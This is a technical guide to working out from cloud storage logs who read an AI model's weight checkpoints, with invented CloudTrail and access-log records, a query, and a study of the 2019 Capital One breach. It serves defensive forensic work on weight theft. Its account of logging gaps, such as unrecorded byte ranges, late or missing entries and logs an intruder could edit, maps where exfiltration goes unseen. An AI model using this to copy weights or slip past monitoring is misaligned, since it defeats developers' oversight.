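# Finding Out Who Read a Model Checkpoint from Cloud Storage Logs

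## How model checkpoints are stored and what counts as a read

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model without its developer. Developers store them in large files, mostly on cloud storage services and the shared disks of computing clusters. When a developer suspects a break-in, its investigators check the storage systems' records to find out which files the intruder read, under which account, and how much of each file the system sent. The records are sometimes enough to establish this, but they are often incomplete because several services don't log individual reads unless the customer turns that logging on. To interpret the records, investigators need to know something about the files and how ordinary programs fetch them.

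### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, sometimes with the extra data needed to resume training. Training runs can last for weeks on machines that fail, so developers save checkpoints throughout. The last one, usually after further refinement, becomes the model that customers use. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the checkpointing system used by ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Its training checkpoints hold the weights, the optimizer state, and smaller items such as the position in the training data and the state of the random number generator. The optimizer state is the training algorithm's working data, which consists of a second, more precise copy of every weight and two running averages for each.

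Optimizer state takes up most of a full training checkpoint. A weight commonly occupies 2 bytes, and the optimizer state adds three numbers of 4 bytes each, for a total of 14 bytes per weight. Gossman, Maurya and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Checkpoint/Restore I/O Strategies and Patterns*, measured a 42 GB checkpoint for a model with 3 billion parameters (roughly, weights), which matches that total. Running a model requires only the weights, so someone who read one seventh of a full training checkpoint may have the whole model, depending on which files they read. ByteDance's system makes the files easy to tell apart because each worker process writes its model state and optimizer state separately. The optimizer files also include the more precise copy of the weights, so an investigator can't dismiss a read because it touched only optimizer state.

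### Where the copies sit

An object store is a cloud service that keeps files as named objects in containers called buckets and serves them over HTTP. Amazon S3 (part of Amazon Web Services, or AWS), Google Cloud Storage and Azure Blob Storage are object stores. An object's full name within its bucket is its object key. A parallel file system is storage that many cluster machines mount as a shared disk and read at once. It keeps file names and locations on a metadata server and file contents on separate storage servers, so a machine must contact both to open and read a file.

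A checkpoint usually passes through several of these places. The training program moves the weights from GPU memory to the machine's main memory, perhaps to a local disk, and then to the parallel file system. A later job may copy the finished checkpoint to an object store, for safekeeping or for use in another data centre, and the machines that serve the model fetch it from there. A copy can remain at each location, with its own records or with none. Wan and colleagues report that before ByteDance built its present system, engineers there ran separate jobs that downloaded a checkpoint, rearranged it for a different number of GPUs and uploaded the result as a new checkpoint. The same weights then existed under two names, and an investigator who knew of only one would have missed any records of access to the other.

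Software can also open and read S3 objects as if they were local files by using Mountpoint, a program that translates each operation into requests to S3. AWS describes it in *Mount an Amazon S3 bucket as a local file system*.

### Shards

Developers usually split a large checkpoint into several files, called shards. This speeds up saving during training because each GPU holds a portion of the model, and its process can write that portion without waiting for the others. Gossman and colleagues counted 132 files for their 3-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, and they estimate that large training runs produce hundreds to thousands of files per checkpoint. For finished models, shards let a program load parameters in parallel. Storage limits are no longer a major reason for sharding. S3 used to limit objects to 5 TB, but AWS announced an increase to 50 TB in December 2025 (*Amazon S3 increases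 the maximum object size to 50 TB*, 2025).

Many openly published models follow the layout of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and maintains the Transformers software library. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library currently splits any checkpoint larger than 50 GB into shards and writes an index file that maps each parameter to its shard. The default in the company's companion library was 5 GB when Hugging Face documented it in 2024, so an investigator should expect to see both sizes.

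A model with one trillion parameters at 2 bytes each has 2 TB of weights, which its developer might store on S3 as 400 shards of 5 GB. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a model of this size, Mistral Large 4, at 1 trillion parameters.

### One download, request by request

Suppose an engineer copies this checkpoint to a server with AWS's Python library. The program first lists the bucket. One listing request returns up to 1,000 objects, according to AWS's *ListObjectsV2*, so a single request can cover all 400 shards. Next the program reads the index file, which is called `model.safetensors.index.json` in Hugging Face's layout. This small file gives the total size of the weights and the shard that holds each parameter. The shards are named like `model-00001-of-00400.safetensors`, so an investigator can tell from any one name how many shards there should be.

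The library then downloads the shards, which takes many more requests because it fetches each 5 GB object in parts. Each request, called a ranged read, specifies a span of bytes, and S3 accepts only one span per request. AWS's *S3 customization reference* gives the defaults: the library splits large downloads into pieces of 8,388,608 bytes (8 MiB) and makes up to ten requests at a time. A shard of 5,000,000,000 bytes therefore takes 597 requests, 596 for full pieces and one for the remaining 389,632 bytes, and the 400 shards take 238,800.

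AWS's command-line tool has the same defaults, 8 MB and ten concurrent requests, in the guide that AWS publishes for it. The French cloud provider OVHcloud, in OVHcloud's *Object Storage*, gives 8 MB or 16 MB as typical sizes. But users can change these settings, and the count moves with them:

| How the 2 TB is stored and fetched | Requests per file | Requests in all |
|---|---|---|
| 400 shards of 5 GB, 8 MiB per request | 597 | 238,800 |
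| 400 shards of 5 GB, 16 MiB per request | 299 | 119,600 |
| 40 shards of 50 GB, 8 MiB per request | 5,961 | 238,440 |
| One object of 2 TB, 8 MiB per request | 238,419 | 238,419 |
| 400 shards of 5 GB, each fetched whole | 1 | 400 |

The number of requests depends heavily on request size and hardly at all on shard size. Some tools request the numbered parts in which the object was uploaded instead of byte ranges. Another AWS software library does this by default, and AWS's *Performance design patterns for Amazon S3* recommends matching the original part boundaries. The count then depends on how the object was uploaded. The same loss could therefore appear in the logs as 400 requests or as 238,800.

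Such a download also need not take long. AWS's faster transfer client aims for ten gigabits per second when it cannot determine the speed of a machine's network connection. At that rate, downloading the 2 TB in pieces of 8 MiB would take about 27 minutes and roughly 150 requests a second.

Training programs read checkpoints differently from download tools. In the restores that Gossman and colleagues studied, a process reads a few bytes of metadata from each file, then an object of a few kilobytes, and then the large blocks of weights, which range from tens of megabytes to tens of gigabytes. ByteDance's loader divides the reading among its workers, which pass the pieces to each other over the links between GPUs. One legitimate restart can therefore appear in a storage log as reads by many machines, none of which read the whole model. An intruder who controlled more than one machine could also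 split the reads, so the investigator has to add them up across machines before concluding that nobody took a complete copy.

### Listing, metadata, contents and copies

People loosely use "access" for several storage operations, most of which return no weights. A listing returns object names and sizes, and can show that somebody was interested in a bucket, and when. A metadata request returns facts about a single object, such as its size and when it was last changed, but not its contents. On AWS, the metadata request *HeadObject* requires the same permission as a download, so investigators need a log that distinguishes the two operations, because permission settings can't show whether an account checked a shard's size or downloaded it.

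Requests for contents are the ones to look for, but some of these also deliver nothing, so counting them without checking their outcomes overstates the loss. A program that already holds a shard can ask S3 to send it only if it has changed. If it hasn't, S3 returns "not modified" without the contents. If the requested key does not exist, S3 returns "not found" when the requester has permission to list the bucket and "access denied" otherwise, according to AWS's *GetObject*. A string of denials may therefore come from somebody guessing at names, and does not establish that the objects existed.

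Copying within the cloud is easy to overlook because S3 moves the data itself, and the contents never pass through the machine that sends the request. A single request can copy up to 5 GB, according to AWS's *CopyObject*, so 400 requests would duplicate the whole example checkpoint. Larger objects are copied in parts, and each part's request identifies the source object and can give a byte range, according to AWS's *UploadPartCopy*. The command-line tool also copies in parts once a file passes its 8 MB threshold, so an ordinary copy command can produce hundreds of log entries per shard. A copy counts as a read of everything it covered. It also adds a new object to the inventory, perhaps in another account, and the investigator has to find out who read that object too.

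### What to establish about each read

A read record is a log entry showing that an identity requested the contents of a named object or file. For each record, an investigator wants to know which object and version was requested, which identity requested it, when and from where, and how many bytes were sent.

The version matters because developers reuse key names. A key ending in `latest` may point to a new set of weights every day. S3 can keep the older versions, and it returns the current one unless the request specifies another. So if a record doesn't include a version, an investigator has to compare it with a history of the key to find out which weights the key held at the time.

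Identifying the reader is harder because programs in the cloud rarely sign in as a person. They take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and receive temporary credentials for it. The period of access under those credentials is a role session, and many machines or people may obtain sessions from the same role. A record that lists the inference servers' role therefore narrows the search to the machines and people that could take on that role, plus anyone who stole credentials from it. The group is wider still when a bucket is mounted with Mountpoint, which uses the credentials in effect at the moment of mounting, as AWS noted when it introduced the program. Reads by several users of one machine can then reach S3 under a single identity.

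The network address helps distinguish a server's requests from those of a thief using its credentials, but only if the thief connected from elsewhere. An intruder working inside the server has the same address as the server. Many machines can also share an address if their cluster sends its traffic through a gateway. The time of a request can be more useful, since the investigator can compare it with the schedule of jobs that should have been running.

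Byte counts can overstate or understate how much of a file someone read. AWS's Python library makes up to five attempts when a download breaks off, so the log can show more bytes sent than the file contains even though the reader still lacks part of it. AWS's *Configuring and using Mountpoint* describes caches that serve repeated reads, so a program that reads a shard from a local cache may not need to fetch its contents from S3 again. The investigator needs to work out coverage, the share of an object's distinct bytes that a reader received, using the byte ranges as well as the totals.

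### The ordinary readers

A thief's reads are mixed in with many legitimate ones. Over six months on ByteDance's platform, Wan and colleagues counted how often a program had to load a checkpoint into a different arrangement of GPUs from the one that saved it. This happened in 1,870 training restarts, 13,080 moves from one training stage to the next and 19,844 evaluation runs, or about 190 loads a day across the company's text, image and video models. The total must have been higher, because the count excludes loads into an unchanged arrangement.

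Inference servers, which answer users' requests, also read checkpoints. They load a model when they start, and if a company offers more models than fit in GPU memory, they swap models in and out as demand shifts. If a hundred installations of the trillion-parameter model each load it from S3 at the default request size, they send nearly 24 million requests in total. A thief who downloaded the model once with the same role and tool would add 1 percent to that.

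A checkpoint's age can help the investigator judge whether a read is unusual. ByteDance's engineers noticed that evaluation jobs download new checkpoint files soon after they are created and that reads then fall sharply unless something went wrong in training, so the company moves older files to slower disks. A full read of a months-old intermediate checkpoint is therefore unusual enough to investigate, although it could come from a researcher studying how the model developed. If the developer had moved the files to one of S3's Glacier archive classes that hold objects offline, the reader would first have had to ask S3 to restore them, which gives the investigator a second event to look for. Age doesn't help with the checkpoint that customers are using, because servers keep reading it for as long as the model is in service.

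## Amazon S3: CloudTrail data events and server access logs

Amazon S3 can record reads in two logs, both off by default. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, covers calls to most AWS services and describes in detail the identity behind each call. S3's server access log covers HTTP requests to a single bucket and looks much like a web server's log. AWS's *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 1* recommends access logs for finding out how someone reached an object and CloudTrail for finding out who it was. An investigator who has both logs can match their entries by the ID that S3 assigns to each request.

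### Management events and data events

CloudTrail records actions on an account or bucket, such as creating a bucket or changing its policy, as management events. It classes actions on individual objects, such as downloads, as data events. CloudTrail keeps the last 90 days of management events in a searchable event history without any setup. It doesn't log data events by default, and the event history never shows them, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events*. An investigator who checks that history after a break-in may therefore find plenty of S3 activity but no downloads, even if someone downloaded objects.

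To collect data events, a customer sets up a trail, which delivers events to a bucket, and chooses which kinds to include. AWS charges for each data event, so customers have a reason to choose narrowly. They can limit a trail to one bucket, to keys that start with a given prefix, or to particular operations. AWS's *Logging data events* gives the example of a trail that covers one prefix and logs only writes. On a checkpoint bucket, such a trail would record uploads but not downloads.

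S3 Express One Zone, a faster storage class, keeps objects in directory buckets. AWS gives these buckets a separate data event type, so a trail that covers only ordinary S3 objects misses reads from them.

Before interpreting a lack of logged reads, the investigator has to check what the trail covered on the dates in question. The current settings may be different, but CloudTrail logs changes to a trail as management events, which show when somebody widened or narrowed it. Turning on data events after the break-in doesn't recover records of earlier reads.

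### A GetObject record, field by field

GetObject is the S3 operation that returns an object's contents. The record below is invented and has fewer fields than a real one, but its field names come from AWS's documentation. It describes a read of one 8 MiB piece of the trillion-parameter example checkpoint. The reader is a program on a virtual machine in EC2, AWS's machine rental service.

```json
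{
  "eventTime": "2026-11-14T02:17:41Z",
  "eventName": "GetObject",
  "userIdentity": {
    "type": "AssumedRole",
    "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/inference/i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890",
    "accessKeyId": "ASIAEXAMPLEKEY01",
    "sessionContext": {
      "attributes": { "creationDate": "2026-11-13T23:58:03Z" },
      "ec2RoleDelivery": "2.0"
    }
  },
  "sourceIPAddress": "203.0.113.45",
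  "userAgent": "[aws-cli/2.18.5]",
  "requestParameters": {
    "bucketName": "example-weights",
    "key": "prod/model-00001-of-00400.safetensors"
  },
  "additionalEventData": {
    "AuthenticationMethod": "AuthHeader",
    "bytesTransferredOut": 8388608
  },
  "requestID": "3E57427F33A59F07"
}
```

The identity fields matter most. The type `AssumedRole` means the reader used temporary credentials from a role. The `arn` gives the account number, the role name (`inference`) and the role session name. EC2 uses the virtual machine's ID as the session name, so this record points to one server among the many that share the role. In other cases, the program or person assuming the role supplies the session name, so a session called `alice` isn't good evidence that Alice made the request.

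An administrator can require people to give a source identity when they take on a role. CloudTrail then records that value with everything they do under the role, and under any other role they take on from it, according to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*. For reads by containers or by short-lived functions on AWS's Lambda service, another field can name the resource that received the credentials.

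The access key ID identifies a set of temporary credentials, and the creation date shows when AWS issued them. Together they let an investigator trace a session back to its start. AWS also logs the request for temporary credentials, both in the account that made the request and in the account where the operation took place. That entry contains the new access key ID, so searching for the ID should lead to whoever or whatever obtained the credentials. In this record, `ec2RoleDelivery` shows that the credentials came from the metadata service, which supplies them to programs on an EC2 machine, and gives the service's version. AWS warns that the access key field may be empty in some records.

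A thief who copied the server's credentials would appear with the same role, session and key as the server, so the source address matters. If one access key ID appears first with an inference server's address and then with one outside the company, somebody has probably taken the credentials from the server.

The user agent describes the program that sent the request. In AWS's examples, a download through the S3 website shows the name of a web browser, while a request from the command-line tool shows the tool's version, the operating system and the Python version. If an inference server normally loads models with a Python library, a request from it that used the command-line tool is worth investigating. Because the program supplies this text, the user agent can suggest which program was used but can't prove it.

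`AuthenticationMethod` shows how the request carried its signature. The usual value is `AuthHeader`. `QueryString` indicates a presigned URL, a link with a built-in signature that lets its holder fetch an object without credentials. The identity in the record is then the signer's, so the investigator has to find out who received the link.

The bucket name and key identify the object. A failed request would also have an `errorCode`, such as `AccessDenied`, and this record has none. The `bytesTransferredOut` field gives the number of bytes that S3 sent. AWS's documentation is a little inconsistent about whether CloudTrail records this count. *Amazon S3 audit logging, Part 2* lists bytes transferred among the things that CloudTrail does not capture, but then says the count may be available for some operations, including GetObject, and sums it in one query. AWS's sample event for a read from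 S3 Tables, a related service for tabular data, includes the field with a value of 28,441 bytes. Investigators should confirm that their records contain the count before relying on totals.

The CloudTrail record doesn't include the object's size. To tell whether 8,388,608 bytes was the whole shard or a small part of it, the investigator needs a bucket inventory or the server access log.

### The same request in a server access log

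A server access log has one line per request, with fields separated by spaces. There are currently 27 of them, according to the list in AWS's *Amazon S3 server access log format*. Here is an invented line for the same request, wrapped to fit and with two long identifiers replaced by capitals:

```text
OWNER-ID example-weights [14/Nov/2026:02:17:41 +0000] 203.0.113.45
arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/inference/i-0a1b2c3d4e5f67890
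3E57427F33A59F07 REST.GET.OBJECT prod/model-00001-of-00400.safetensors
"GET /prod/model-00001-of-00400.safetensors HTTP/1.1"
206 - 8388608 5000000000 214 31 "-" "aws-cli/2.18.5" -
HOST-ID SigV4 TLS_AES_128_GCM_SHA256 AuthHeader
example-weights.s3.us-east-1.amazonaws.com TLSv1.3 - - us-east-1
```

Each line in a server access log starts with the bucket's owner, the bucket, the time and the requester's address. It then lists the requester's identity, the request ID, the operation, the key and the first line of the HTTP request. The request ID links the line to the CloudTrail record. A dash means a field is empty or doesn't apply.

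The HTTP status 206 means that S3 returned part of an object. A successful request for a whole object has status 200. One of AWS's published example queries, which ranks the most frequently read objects, counts only status 200, so it would miss all 238,800 requests for pieces of shards in the example download. AWS's query for transfer costs includes both statuses.

The next fields after the status are a dash, which means "no error", the bytes sent, and the object's size. S3 excludes HTTP protocol overhead from the byte count, so the two figures are directly comparable. Here S3 sent 8,388,608 bytes of a 5,000,000,000-byte object, or about 0.17 percent. The size remains available in the log even if someone has since deleted the checkpoint.

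The next two numbers are times in milliseconds. S3 took 214 milliseconds to handle the request, including 31 milliseconds of processing before it sent the first byte. It therefore sent 8 MiB in about 183 milliseconds, or roughly 370 megabits per second. Legitimate servers in the same data centre should show fairly steady rates, so a reader on a distant or slower connection may stand out.

The last field gives the AWS Region (a geographic group of data centres) from which the request came, or a dash if the address is outside AWS. Some private connections also produce a dash, so the investigator has to know how the company's own servers reach S3. If requests from those servers always show `us-east-1`, a run of reads under their role with a dash in this field is suspicious.

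A server access log line includes the role and session name but not the access key ID, the time AWS issued the credentials, the source identity or whether the user signed in with a second factor. It identifies requesters in other AWS accounts only by a canonical user ID, a long string that stands for the account. The version field contains a version only when the request specified one, so it may not show which weights the reader received.

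Both logs record copies differently from downloads. For a copy within S3, the access log has two lines, one for reading the source and one for writing the new object. The read is logged as `REST.COPY.OBJECT_GET`, so a search for `REST.GET.OBJECT` alone won't find it. CloudTrail logs copies as `CopyObject` or `UploadPartCopy`, so an investigator has to search for those events as well as `GetObject`.

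Server access logs can be hard to parse because S3 copies the user agent and parts of the request into each line as the client sent them, including any quotation marks, which can disrupt how a parser splits the line into fields. Yelp generates terabytes of these logs a day and found such lines among them (*S3 server access logs at scale*, 2025). It rewrote its parser to keep the early fields when the rest of a line doesn't match, and it advises readers not to ignore rows that come out empty. The byte count comes after the first free-text field, so an investigator who skips malformed lines may undercount the bytes sent. S3 also encodes special characters in keys, usually twice. Names like `model-00001-of-00400.safetensors` contain none, but a plain search would miss a folder name with a space in it.

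### Neither log records the byte range

Neither log records which bytes a program requested in a ranged read. In *How can I log byte-range information of Byte-Range fetches*, a question on Amazon's support forum, AWS re:Post, a user reports making ranged reads with both logs turned on and finding the range in neither. AWS's reply, about three years old, suggests using the bytes-sent field, which gives the length of each piece but not its position.

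Current documentation is consistent with that test. The requested range is missing from AWS's list of access log fields, from the newer JSON version of the log in AWS's *Log format in CloudWatch Logs*, and from the sample GetObject event for S3 Tables. CloudFront, AWS's content delivery network, does log the start and end of each requested range, and has since 2019, according to AWS's *Amazon CloudFront now provides seven new data fields in access logs* (2019). That helps only if whoever read the checkpoint fetched it through CloudFront, which is unlikely for private model weights.

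Because of this gap, totals alone can't prove that a reader downloaded a whole file. If one reader made 597 successful requests for a shard, with the byte counts of a complete download at the default settings, the reader could still have fetched one full-sized piece twice and missed another. Standard tools rarely do this, and the short final piece is good evidence that the reader reached the end of the file. If the log is complete, a total well below the file's size is stronger evidence that the download was incomplete, because a reader can't receive more distinct bytes than S3 sent.

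Tools that request numbered parts leave a more detailed record in the access log. The log includes each request's URL, which contains the part number, so it should show which parts the reader requested. Byte ranges are sent in a header instead. An investigator who knows the part size used for the upload can convert the part numbers into positions in the file.

### Delivery, completeness and tampering

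AWS's *Logging options for Amazon S3* compares the two logs at length and recommends CloudTrail for recording actions on buckets and objects. The differences that matter most to an investigation are these:

| | CloudTrail data events | Server access logs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual delivery time | About 5 minutes | Within a few hours |
| Completeness | Best effort | Best effort, with an explicit warning about gaps |
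| Check for altered log files | Available | None |
| Delivery to another AWS account | Yes | Only through CloudWatch Logs |
| Scope | Can be limited to a prefix | Whole bucket |
| Recipients | Requester's account and bucket owner | Bucket owner |
| Access key and session details | Yes | No |
| Object size, HTTP status and timing | No | Yes |

AWS's *Logging requests with server access logging* states that server access logs are not "a complete accounting of all requests". A log entry may arrive long after the request, arrive twice or never arrive, although AWS describes loss and duplication as rare. For about an hour after a customer turns logging on, S3 may log some requests and not others, so a team that enables it during an incident can't treat the first hour's logs as complete.

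Yelp found that less than 0.001 percent of its access log records arrived more than a couple of days late, though some took nine days. If the same rate applied to the 238,800 requests of the example download, at most two or three records would be that late. Late records might be clustered, though, because S3 groups records into files before delivering them. The figure covers only records that arrived. Yelp doesn't report how many were lost, which would be hard to measure without a second log for comparison.

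An investigator can catch late records by repeating the search after about ten days, and can remove lines with duplicate request IDs. It also helps to find out what has happened to the logs since delivery. Yelp converts each day's raw files to a compact format and marks the originals for deletion. Its daily process doesn't wait for late records, though the company can add them later. At a company with a similar system, the converted table could lack late records that still exist in the raw files. Older logs may also be hard to search. S3 used to put all of a bucket's log files in one flat sequence, and it added the option of sorting them by date in November 2023. Yelp had buckets with so many files in the old layout that Athena, AWS's service for running SQL queries on files in S3, could no longer query them.

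CloudTrail's advantage in completeness is smaller than its reputation suggests. AWS describes its delivery as best effort too, in the second part of its audit logging series, though without the same warning about missing records. CloudTrail is clearly better protected against tampering. If the customer has enabled log file validation, CloudTrail regularly produces a signed list of the log files it has delivered, with a cryptographic hash of each, which investigators can use to detect changed or deleted files. This check covers only delivered files, so it can't show that every request was recorded. Access logs have no equivalent, and until 2026 they could only go to a bucket in the same account as the data, where an intruder with enough control of the account could have edited them.

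When someone reads a checkpoint from an outside account, CloudTrail sends the object-level entry to both that account and the bucket owner, even if the bucket owner doesn't own the object. A developer can therefore see these reads from its bucket without the cooperation of an unknown account holder, as long as its own trail included data events.

### Failed requests that leave no record

Both logs omit some failed requests. CloudTrail doesn't record requests with invalid credentials or requests that S3 redirected because they went to the wrong address. It does record requests from anonymous users and from valid identities that lacked permission. Access logs include requests that failed authentication, but omit wrong-Region redirects for Regions that opened after 20 March 2019 and requests so malformed that S3 couldn't tell which bucket they were for.

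Companies often connect their private networks to S3 through a VPC endpoint, a private gateway with its own access policy. If that policy blocks a request, neither CloudTrail data events nor server access logs record it for the requester or the bucket owner. CloudTrail can record such denials as network activity events, a separate class that the customer has to enable.

These omissions matter little in establishing what an intruder took, because S3 didn't return an object's contents in any of these cases. If a program followed a redirect and succeeded, it made a second request, which should be in the log. The missing failures matter more in working out when an intrusion began. If an intruder spent a week trying expired keys before finding a valid one, CloudTrail would not show those attempts, and investigators reading the first entry could think the intruder was better informed than they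 were.

### Listing the readers of a checkpoint

Once CloudTrail is logging data events, an Athena query can list everyone who read a checkpoint. The query below uses the table layout from the second part of AWS's audit logging series. It finds successful downloads of keys under `prod/` and totals the bytes each reader downloaded from each object.

```sql
SELECT useridentity.arn AS reader,
       useridentity.accesskeyid AS access_key,
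       sourceipaddress AS address,
       json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.key') AS object_key,
       count(*) AS requests,
       sum(try_cast(json_extract_scalar(
           additionaleventdata, '$.bytesTransferredOut')
           AS bigint)) AS bytes_sent
FROM cloudtrail_s3_events
WHERE account = '111122223333'
  AND region = 'us-east-1'
  AND timestamp BETWEEN '2026/11/13' AND '2026/11/15'
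  AND eventname = 'GetObject'
  AND errorcode IS NULL
  AND json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.bucketName')
      = 'example-weights'
  AND json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.key') LIKE 'prod/%'
GROUP BY 1, 2, 3, 4
ORDER BY 1, 2, 3, 4;
```

If a reader downloaded the whole example checkpoint once at the default settings, the result has 400 shard rows, each with 597 requests and 5,000,000,000 bytes, plus a row for the index file. Grouping by address as well as identity can separate a thief's reads from the server's. A long-running server may appear under several access keys because its temporary credentials expire and AWS replaces them, so its rows need to be added together.

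The dates cover a day on either side of the suspected download because CloudTrail stores its logs in daily folders and can put an event from near midnight in the wrong one. AWS advises checking the neighbouring day for such events. The account should be the one that owns the bucket. If whoever read the checkpoint belonged to another account in the same company, CloudTrail will have delivered the event to both accounts, and querying both would count the bytes twice.

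The query counts requests as well as bytes because some events have no byte count. It leaves those events out of the sum but still counts the requests, so a row with hundreds of requests and few bytes should be checked against the original records. The query doesn't find copies, which need a separate search. AWS's *Identifying Amazon S3 requests using CloudTrail* gives similar examples, including a query for anonymous requests, which should return no results for a bucket of model weights.

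Grouping the access logs by requester, remote address and object key, and summing the bytes sent, gives a similar list. It would lack access keys but could include each object's size, which makes it easier to see which shards a reader finished downloading.

### Access logs in CloudWatch, and summaries in CloudTrail

Since 29 June 2026, S3 has been able to send server access logs to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's service for storing and searching logs, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 server access logs now deliver to Amazon CloudWatch Logs* (2026). The entries arrive as JSON with named fields, which removes the problem of stray quotation marks. Customers can collect logs from several accounts and Regions in one place, encrypt them with their own keys and set alarms on them. AWS can also keep a copy as a table that customers can query directly in Athena. The option isn't available in AWS's China or US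 government Regions, and customers pay by the volume of logs ingested.

The main benefit for an investigator is that the logs can now be stored in an account the intruder didn't control. The entries are otherwise much the same. They still take up to a few hours to arrive, and AWS warns that these logs may be incomplete too.

In November 2025, AWS added event aggregation to CloudTrail, which summarizes data events over five-minute periods (AWS, 2025). Customers can request summaries by operation, resource or user. The summaries are useful for noticing a large download. At about 150 requests a second, the example download would add some 45,000 GetObject calls to each full five-minute summary for nearly half an hour, which would stand out for a bucket that is normally quiet.

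CloudTrail's aggregated events are much less useful for working out what happened. AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for aggregated events* defines only one calculation, a count of events, so the summaries contain no byte totals. In the S3 examples in AWS's *Aggregating data events*, the counts are for whole buckets, with no object keys. A summary also counts each property separately. AWS's sample of 30 calls splits them 20 and 10 between two resources, 20 and 10 between two identities, and 20 and 10 between two addresses, but the summary doesn't show whether the same 20 calls make up each of the larger counts. If a summary shows that a researcher's account made 50 requests in a period when the company's programs read both a checkpoint bucket and a bucket of test data, an investigator can't tell which bucket the researcher read.

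The detailed events remain available alongside the aggregated summaries. But a company might keep the summaries for years and delete the detailed events after a few months to save on storage. An investigator looking into an old intrusion might then know the minute when reads of a bucket surged, but not which shards the reader took.

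## The Capital One breach of 2019

Capital One, a US bank and credit card company, kept credit card applications in Amazon S3. In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied data on about 106 million people from the bank's buckets. She used a misconfigured firewall to obtain temporary credentials for one of the bank's AWS roles. Capital One didn't notice until an outsider emailed it on July 17. The bank confirmed the intrusion on July 19, and the FBI arrested Thompson on July 29.

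Court records partly describe how the bank worked out what she had read. The most detailed is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), which FBI agent Joel Martini signed on the day of the arrest. Martini relied on what Capital One reported to the FBI about the contents of the logs.

### From a posted file to the logs

The July 17 email linked to a file on GitHub. The file was timestamped April 21 and contained the address of a Capital One server, three commands and a list of more than 700 "folders or buckets". The first command obtained credentials for a role whose partly redacted name ends in `WAF-Role`. The second listed the bank's buckets, and the third, which Martini calls the Sync Command, copied files from them.

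Capital One ran the commands and found that they still worked, so the intruder could have been reading files right up to that week. The list matched the bank's own bucket names, which showed that whoever wrote the file had obtained a list of its storage. Capital One then searched its logs and found that someone had run the listing command on April 21, at the time stamped on the file. The matching time linked the list to one request in the logs, and so to a role and a network address.

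But the April 21 entry was only a listing, so it didn't show that anyone had taken data. The evidence of copying was a month older. Capital One connected it to the same intruder because the earlier activity involved similar unusual traffic through the same firewall. The U.S. Department of Justice complaint describes these log entries:

| Date in 2019 | Activity | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
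| March 12 | Attempt to reach the bank's data | IPredator |
| March 22 | The role listed buckets several times | Tor |
| March 22 | The role copied files, including credit card applications, in several runs | IPredator, for a number of the runs |
| April 21 | The role listed buckets | IPredator |

IPredator sells VPN connections, which replace a user's network address with one of the company's own. Tor is a free network that also hides users' addresses. The three IPredator addresses all began with 46.246, which gave the bank a pattern to search for. The role did not normally list buckets, so every listing it made was suspicious.

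An AI developer could apply the same test to stolen credentials for an inference role, since that role doesn't normally need to list every bucket in the account. The thief's reads of the weights would stand out less, because the inference servers also read them.

The logs led to a role and a VPN company, neither of which identified a person. Martini identified Thompson from the GitHub file's web address, which included her full name, and from linked pages with her résumé. An April 19 post from the same GitHub account listed servers whose addresses began with 46.246.

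### Whether Capital One logged individual reads

Martini doesn't name the logging product. The best evidence that Capital One had object-level records is a statement in the U.S. Department of Justice complaint about one of the files copied on March 22, a data table in the Parquet format. According to the bank's logs, this was the only time the role accessed that file between January 1 and July 20, 2019. To establish that, the bank needed more than six months of records that identified both the object and the reader. CloudTrail data events or server access logs could have supplied those records, but management events couldn't have.

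The command used to copy the data is further evidence. *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, by Novaes Neto, Madnick and colleagues, identifies it as the sync command of AWS's command-line tool. S3 has no sync operation of its own, so the tool lists the files in a bucket and then requests each one it needs. Capital One therefore probably recognised the command from a series of individual requests.

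The dates also show that the bank had kept logs for longer than AWS does by default. On July 19, the April listing was 89 days old and the March activity was 119 days old. If CloudTrail's free event history covered 90 days then, as it does now, it would still have included the April listing but not the March activity.

Rich (2019), in *What We Know about the Capital One Data Breach*, a post for the security research firm Securosis, thought that Capital One had reconstructed events "likely through CloudTrail logs". That is a good guess for the listings, because a request for the names of all the buckets in an account wouldn't appear in a single bucket's access log. Either log is consistent with the complaint's account of the file reads. Rich also wrote that CloudTrail captures everything that touches AWS's programming interfaces, but this overstates its coverage, because CloudTrail doesn't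 record data events by default.

Novaes Neto and colleagues mention CloudTrail only as an example of a service that can record such commands. They also write, citing the FBI, that the sync command gave Thompson access to more than 700 buckets. Martini claimed only that the file listed more than 700 names and that Capital One confirmed the commands could extract data from some of them. An investigator who made the same mistake with a checkpoint bucket would conclude that the intruder had stolen every model they saw listed. Madnick, who is at MIT, also worked on a later study of the breach, Khan, Kabanov and colleagues' *A Systematic Analysis of the Capital One Data Breach* (2023).

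The complaint doesn't state how many files were copied or how many bytes were sent. Krebs on Security (2019) reported a download of nearly 30 GB, and Novaes Neto and colleagues give the same figure. That is about the size of six of the 400 shards in the trillion-parameter example, so an alarm that triggered only when terabytes left the network would have missed it.

### Records that nobody was watching

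Capital One's logs had contained evidence of the copying for 117 days when the tip arrived. Novaes Neto and colleagues conclude that the bank logged all the malicious access but did not block it or raise an alert.

Staff worked quickly once they knew what to look for. Michael Fisk, the bank's deputy chief information security officer, learned of the email on the morning of July 18, according to *Clouded Judgment*, an account of the case and trial in the magazine Seattle Met (Cassidy, 2023). The bank confirmed the intrusion the next day. Its search for reads of the Parquet file ran to July 20, which suggests it was already checking individual files by then. Martini signed the complaint 12 days after the tip.

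Logs that nobody monitors can still help a company reconstruct a breach quickly, if it has kept them. But Capital One had an unusually good lead, because Thompson's own file showed the server, the role, the commands and a time.

The bank had done much less about an earlier warning. In May 2019 someone gave an AWS engineer a handwritten note at a company event in Seattle, describing a security weakness at a network address that turned out to be Capital One's. AWS told the bank, which found nothing it thought worth pursuing, Cassidy reports. The bank's logs already showed the March copying. The note had no date or role name to search for, but a review of what the server's role had been doing might still have found the listings.

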